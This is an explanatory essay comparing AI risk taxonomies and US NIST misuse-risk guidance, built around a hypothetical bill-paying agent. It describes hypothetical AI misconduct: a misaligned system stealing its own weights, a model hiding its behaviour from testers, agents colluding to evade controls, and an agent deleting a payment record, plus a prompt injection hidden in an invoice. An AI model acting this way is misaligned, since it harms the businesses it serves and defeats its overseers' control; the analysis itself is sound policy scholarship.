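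Shah, who had defended "accident" in 2023, was the first author of a Google DeepMind paper that did without it two years later. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, described four areas of risk from AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental work:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer. Using includes asking, modifying and deploying.
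- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm, through a fairly short sequence of outputs, without knowing that they would have harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. The user did not ask for or intend the harm either.
- **Structural risks:** no human or AI intends the harm, and it develops slowly enough that in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it.

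"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (2025) groups risks by the measures that would reduce them. Misuse and misalignment both involve an adversary, a person in the first case and the AI in the second. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes, while structural risks often need new norms or institutions. The areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would involve both misalignment and misuse.

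"Knowingly" has a technical meaning here. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system doesn't have to be able to state the reason, but researchers must in principle be able to detect it in the model's internal activity. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. If a chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

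Shah and colleagues use a very broad notion of knowledge. They count a lending system that rejects too many applicants from minority groups as misaligned if some part of the model responds to the applicants' minority status. Earlier writers had classified algorithmic bias first as misuse and then as an accident, so the same problem was put in three categories between 2018 and 2025.

Defining misuse by the developer's intent helps with the tricked chatbot, because the user is plainly acting against the developer's wishes. But it leaves out developers who mean harm. If a government builds an AI to hunt dissidents and uses it to do so, nobody is acting against the developer's intent, so it is not misuse by this definition. It would count as malicious use under the 2018 report's definition and as state weaponization under Critch and Russell's.

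### One payment, six explanations

A hypothetical case shows how much the three schemes differ. A company buys an AI agent to pay its bills, and the agent sends money to the wrong account. The case assumes that this happens at thousands of companies, because Critch and Russell deal only with harm to a whole society. Except where stated otherwise in the table, the agent's vendor expected it to have a large and beneficial effect. The repository's timing label is the same throughout because every payment happens after deployment.

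| What happened | Critch and Russell | *The AI risk repository* | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An employee ordered a fraud | Worse than expected, or criminal weaponization if the employee counts as a creator | Human, intentional | Misuse |
| (b) An outsider hid an instruction in an invoice | Worse than expected, or criminal weaponization if the outsider counts as a creator | Human, intentional | Misuse, if the outsider counts as a user |
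| (c) The agent misread the invoice | Worse than expected | AI, unintentional | Mistake |
| (d) The agent misread it, and the vendor had known of the fault | Willful indifference | AI, unintentional, or human, intentional | Mistake |
| (e) The agent knowingly acted against the company's wishes | Worse than expected | AI, intentional | Misalignment |
| (f) Competition had led every firm to drop its checks | Diffusion of responsibility, if many vendors built such agents | Human or other, unintentional | Structural risk |

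The hidden instruction is a prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system will follow them. The user here is the company, which intended no harm. Shah and colleagues probably meant their definition of misuse to include such attacks, since they compared it with the 2018 report's malicious use, which includes compromising somebody else's AI system. Read literally, though, the definition requires a user who intends harm. Without one, the payment looks like a mistake, and it might even be misalignment if training left the agent with a tendency to obey any text that resembles an order.

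An ordinary misreading can also change category depending on its cause. If the agent paid the wrong account because a coffee stain hid part of the number, the reason was extrinsic and the payment was a mistake. But suppose the agent had learned to fill in unclear digits from the account number of the supplier it paid most often. That habit is inside the system and the vendor wouldn't endorse it, so it seems to meet the test for misalignment. Yet Shah and colleagues also attributed mistakes to a lack of capability, which surely includes poor reading.

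The vendor's knowledge of the fault changes the classification most clearly for Critch and Russell, who would move the case from Type 3 to Type 4. Shah and colleagues would classify the case the same way regardless, because they ask what the AI knew and what the user intended. In the repository, the labels depend on which decision the coder chooses to classify. If the coder chooses the vendor's decision to sell a faulty agent, and the losses were expected, the case gets the same labels as the employee's fraud.

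An agent that knowingly defies the company is misaligned in Shah and colleagues' sense only if it is also defying the vendor that developed it. If the vendor had secretly designed it to skim money from customers, it would not be misaligned in this sense, and Critch and Russell would call this criminal weaponization.

Competition is difficult for a different reason. The structural explanation fits the industry-wide pattern better than it fits one payment, because any single firm could have kept its checks and avoided its own loss. Critch and Russell's account also requires many vendors. If a single company had made all the agents, it would already have been the answer to their first question, however hard its customers were competing.

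A court deciding who should bear the loss would want to know what the vendor knew, so Critch and Russell would help it more. An engineer trying to prevent the next bad payment would probably get more help from DeepMind's areas, but may find that fixing one problem makes another worse.

### When obedience makes misuse easier

If the vendor trains its agent to follow the user's orders more faithfully, the agent becomes less likely to defy the company but may become more useful to the dishonest employee. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung made this argument about AGI, which they define as AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. A misaligned AGI might try to take power from humanity because power is useful for almost any goal. But people who want to use an AGI to seize power need it to carry out their plans reliably, which a badly misaligned one might not do.

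They found the same tension in existing techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers use these ratings to train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to a malicious user. Harmlessness makes it less useful to them, but users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Someone with enough access can also use the same techniques to give a model harmful goals. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a variant in which a language model supplies the feedback, acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

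Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung did not think the tradeoff was inevitable. It depends partly on whose goals the system shares. An AGI that served the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally would leave its operators no one to exploit. Partial alignment might also be enough to prevent a takeover without making the system reliable enough for an elaborate plot, though it could instead fail to prevent a takeover and still make such a plot possible. Another possibility is static alignment, where a system's goals match people's goals at one time but do not follow later changes. A payment agent with the fixed goal of paying genuine bills would not turn to fraud just because an employee did. But such a system may become misaligned as people's goals change.

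They were less hopeful about these options in practice, because anyone able to retrain a system can replace its broad goals with their own. They saw more promise in robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable given unusual or hostile inputs. Governance might reduce both risks at once, for example through outside risk assessments, clearer liability and less racing between developers. They did not recommend abandoning alignment, and conceded that the argument was necessarily speculative and covered only a few techniques.

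The tradeoff between alignment and misuse risk also depends on what "aligned" means. It is hard to avoid if an aligned agent obeys its user, but if the agent follows its developer's intent, as in Shah and colleagues' definitions, and the developer wants it to refuse fraud, then better alignment should make it harder for an employee to commit fraud with it. Developers could still misuse their own systems, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung considered the most straightforward misuse scenario.

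## Misuse risk in official guidance, law and company policy, 2023–2026

Governments adopted this vocabulary in the autumn of 2023. The UK government's introduction to its AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, concentrated on two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as a bad actor using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, the policy term for AI systems acting outside human direction or oversight. The summit's declaration referred to "intentional misuse", as GiveWell had in 2015.

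Two days before the summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe AI, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for developers of powerful models. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted some of these guidelines. One of its documents, NIST AI 800-1, was entirely about misuse risk.

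### The two drafts of NIST AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* for public comment in July 2024. Its glossary defines misuse risk as "a risk that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". Since the definition contains the word it defines, most of its meaning comes from "deliberately" and "to cause harm". The draft also describes the risk that people will misuse models "to deliberately harm public safety", so the harm must be deliberate as well as the act. This is close to malicious use in the 2018 report.

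One of the draft's examples, generating intimate images of real people without their consent, fits the definition badly. Someone who makes such an image for private use may have no wish to hurt the person in it, even though the image does hurt them.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. It keeps the first draft's definition and adds that risk combines the probability of a harm with its magnitude. Both drafts exclude accidental harm to public safety, but only in a note. The main text of the 2024 draft also excludes bias, discrimination and hallucination (confident false statements by a model) by name, while the 2025 draft states only that it does not address every important risk.

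Both versions are voluntary and set seven objectives, mainly for the companies that first develop a model:

| | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk |
| 2 | Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk |
| 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
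| 4 | Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments |
| 5 | Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments |
| 6 | Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse |
| 7 | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices |

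Most of the new wording changes little, but the words "if necessary" matter more, because a developer that publishes its model's weights no longer needs to protect them from theft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the 2025 draft, mentioned changes to make the guidelines more useful to developers of open models.

The second objective changed more than its title suggests. In 2024 the institute wanted developers to set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat they identified. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) wanted these thresholds to be numerical. For example, a developer might promise not to deploy a model in a way that carried more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing over 1,000 people. MIRI conceded that nobody had a good method for checking whether a model met such a limit. Schuett, Williams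 and colleagues argued in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that risk estimates should not determine deployment decisions in this way. They suggested thresholds based on what a model can do. The 2025 draft is closer to their view, since it calls for developers to match each worrying capability with suitable precautions.

A central tool in both drafts is the threat profile, a description of one way in which a malicious actor might use the model. In 2024 a profile named the capability, the actor and the malicious task. The 2025 glossary gives it four parts, which a hypothetical attack on a hospital can illustrate:

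- **The task:** breaking into the hospital's network.
- **The actor:** a criminal gang.
- **The way the actor uses the model:** having it search the hospital's software for flaws and write code to exploit them.
- **The mechanism of harm:** the gang locks the patients' records and demands a ransom, which delays treatment.

A hostile government with the same model would need a separate profile, because it might use the same capability differently. But every profile needs a threat actor, so none covers a developer who is merely careless.

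The 2025 draft also limits its scope to marginal risk, meaning the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. Suppose an attack that would kill 1,000 people has a 1% chance of happening in a given year without the model and a 1.2% chance with it. Expected deaths rise from 10 to 12, and the marginal risk is the extra 2. The 2024 draft already included guidance for developers to compare a model's help with whatever else an attacker could use. Abbate and Lekas, of the software industry association SIIA, had asked for a marginal-risk framework, which they thought could help distinguish the risks of open models from those of more controlled ones.

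Measuring marginal risk keeps developers from treating a model as dangerous for repeating what is in any library. But the institute included existing AI models in the baseline, so the measure can miss risk that builds up across releases. If ten companies in turn each release a model that raises the chance of the attack by 0.2 percentage points over the previous one, each can report a small marginal risk, even though together they have raised the chance from 1% to 3%.

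### Deception and human control

The 2024 draft's list of possible misuses includes the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation". This wording resembles part of Executive Order 14110, which defined the "dual-use foundation models" that the guidelines cover. These are large, broadly applicable models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

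The order did not specify who would be evading control. A smuggler who evades human oversight by having a model forge customs papers is misusing the model. But escaping "human control" more naturally describes an AI system that deceives the people in charge of it, which is loss of control. The U.S. AI Safety Institute listed deception as something a model might "aid", which made it a form of misuse, with a person doing the deceiving.

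In the 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute dropped deception from the list but kept the order's definition, which includes evasion of human control, in a footnote and the glossary. NIST did not mention this change when it listed the main updates.

Suppose a company has a large model with no unusual ability in weapons or hacking, but which is very good at hiding its behaviour from testers. The model seems to meet the order's definition, so the guidelines apply and the company must write threat profiles. It can write one for a fraudster who might use the model's ability to deceive, but not for the danger that the model will deceive the company of its own accord, because that danger involves no malicious person. In that case, the capability that brought the model under the guidelines falls outside the risk they are meant to manage.

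### Objections to the scope

According to NIST, more than 70 experts commented on the 2024 draft, and several groups thought its scope was too narrow. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called misalignment an "equally important" concern and asked NIST either to write similar guidelines for it or to expand these to cover it. MIRI also hoped for later guidance on accidents and misalignment. It pointed out that careless malicious people can make those risks worse, for instance by using a powerful model to speed up unsafe AI development. Such misuse might end in an accident that even the malicious person did not want.

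The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected to the exclusion of bias and hallucination. One heading in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) is "Sociotechnical AI risks are misuse risks". EPIC argued that attackers can exploit a model's biases to reconstruct its training data, or deliberately introduce biases, for example into a financial model to destabilise markets. These examples give developers worried about misuse good reason to look for bias, but they don't show that all bias is misuse, because a biased lending model can harm applicants even when nobody deliberately misuses it.

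In its comment on the 2025 draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, accepted that one document could not cover everything. It emphasised that the draft's exclusion of accidental harm should not deter developers from managing it. CDT also noted that many of the recommended practices, such as testing a model thoroughly before release and monitoring for harm afterwards, help with other risks.

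Schuett and colleagues worried, more practically, that developers could not tell whether the guidelines applied to them. They estimated that companies had already released at least 180 models that clearly met the order's criteria for training method and size. It was much less clear which of these performed well enough at dangerous tasks to count. They thought that few, if any, posed serious risks at the time. But they suggested extending at least parts of the guidance to some specialised tools for designing biological molecules, which might be dangerous without being foundation models.

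The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised the objection that bears most directly on intent in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025). It argued that as AI agents multiply and interact, the causal connection between the original deployer's intent and the eventual outcome will weaken. The 2025 draft warned developers about insiders, meaning staff who might steal or abuse a model. The institute recommended treating the model itself as a possible insider threat, since agents might drift from their intended scope or even collude to get around controls. It suggested adding this to the sixth objective, "Monitor and respond to misuse", which would have extended a guideline on misuse to cover misalignment, even where no person had malicious intent.

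### What became of the guidelines

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft of its misuse-risk guidance. NIST still took comments until 15 March. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

NIST seems never to have published a final version of AI 800-1. In early December 2026, its list of news from the centre still included the 2025 draft but no final version, though this doesn't prove that none was published.

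By then the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, appears here to be largely a new official name for AI. NIST (2025) had called the centre industry's main government contact for testing "commercial AI systems", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has the same description with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are the dangers AI 800-1 treated in most detail, but the word "misuse" does not appear in the mandate.

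Some work on misuse risk may continue under the name "uplift", which usually means how much an AI system adds to what a person could otherwise do. This is close to marginal risk. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring uplift.

### Other official and company schemes

The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its second edition, published in February 2026 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts both unreliable systems and loss of control as malfunctions. This use of "malfunction" resembles the older, broad use of "accident", and is just as awkward for a system that skilfully escapes oversight.

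The leading companies also separate misuse from misalignment, but at different points in their frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 groups dangerous capabilities under the headings of misuse, misalignment, and AI research and development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 starts from capabilities, such as hacking, and makes the distinction in its safeguards, some of which protect against malicious users and others against a misaligned model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026 has thresholds for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and a separate threshold for models in a position to carry out serious sabotage.

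Under this arrangement, OpenAI does not have to decide in advance whether a person or the model itself would use a capability to cause harm. But the two cases may need quite different safeguards, because refusing harmful requests does not stop an agent that attacks without being asked.

### Misuse without malice

In product-safety standards, "misuse" does not require ill will. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair maker should expect this and allow for it in the design, even if the chair was not meant for standing on.

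The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adopted the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It covers use outside an AI system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended use. Suppose a company sells software to help recruiters compare candidates they have already interviewed, and a manager uses it to reject hundreds of applicants whom nobody has met. The manager is trying to save time and means the applicants no harm, so this isn't misuse under NIST's definition. It may well be reasonably foreseeable misuse under the Act, in which case the provider should have assessed the risks.

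The two senses can overlap, because malicious behaviour is often predictable. The main difference is that NIST's definition starts with someone's bad purpose, while the product-safety definition starts with what the provider could have expected and treats the user's motive as secondary. In its guidelines, NIST still asks developers to guard against malicious use.

OpenAI used the word "misuse" in court to argue that a user bore responsibility for harm. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to it. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and pleaded that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse," "unforeseeable" use and "improper" use of ChatGPT. It cited its terms, which required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT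 for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI used misuse as a defence, whereas under the AI Act foreseeable misuse gives the provider a duty. Both uses of the term are nearer to its product-safety sense than to that of AI 800-1, which concerns threats to public safety from malicious actors. California's standard jury instruction on the defence requires the misuse to be so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, so a breach of the terms of use would not be enough by itself. The question would be whether OpenAI should have expected a distressed teenager to use a chatbot in this way.

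### Who instructed the agent

NIST's publications from late 2026 still use the term "misuse", now for one of several sources of harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes cyberattacks on SI systems from harms that arise from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". *Concrete Problems* also separates attacking a system from misusing one.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" without relying on the word "misuse". Such an incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or the measures meant to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A footnote adds that actions resulting from a prompt injection or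 a deliberately planted backdoor count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident.

In variant (b) of the payment example, an outsider hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent makes a payment that breaks the company's rules. The payment is not a control incident, because an adversarial source directed it. This settles a case that DeepMind's definition of misuse left unclear. If the agent had made the same payment without any instruction, it could have been a control incident. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of such incidents, and they do not require the agent to have known it was doing wrong.

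The rule applies to each action separately. If the hidden text asked only for a payment, and the agent then deleted the record of the payment on its own, the deletion could still be a control incident. Investigators would also have to find the hidden text. If the invoice containing it were lost, an outsider's attack could look like an agent acting on its own.
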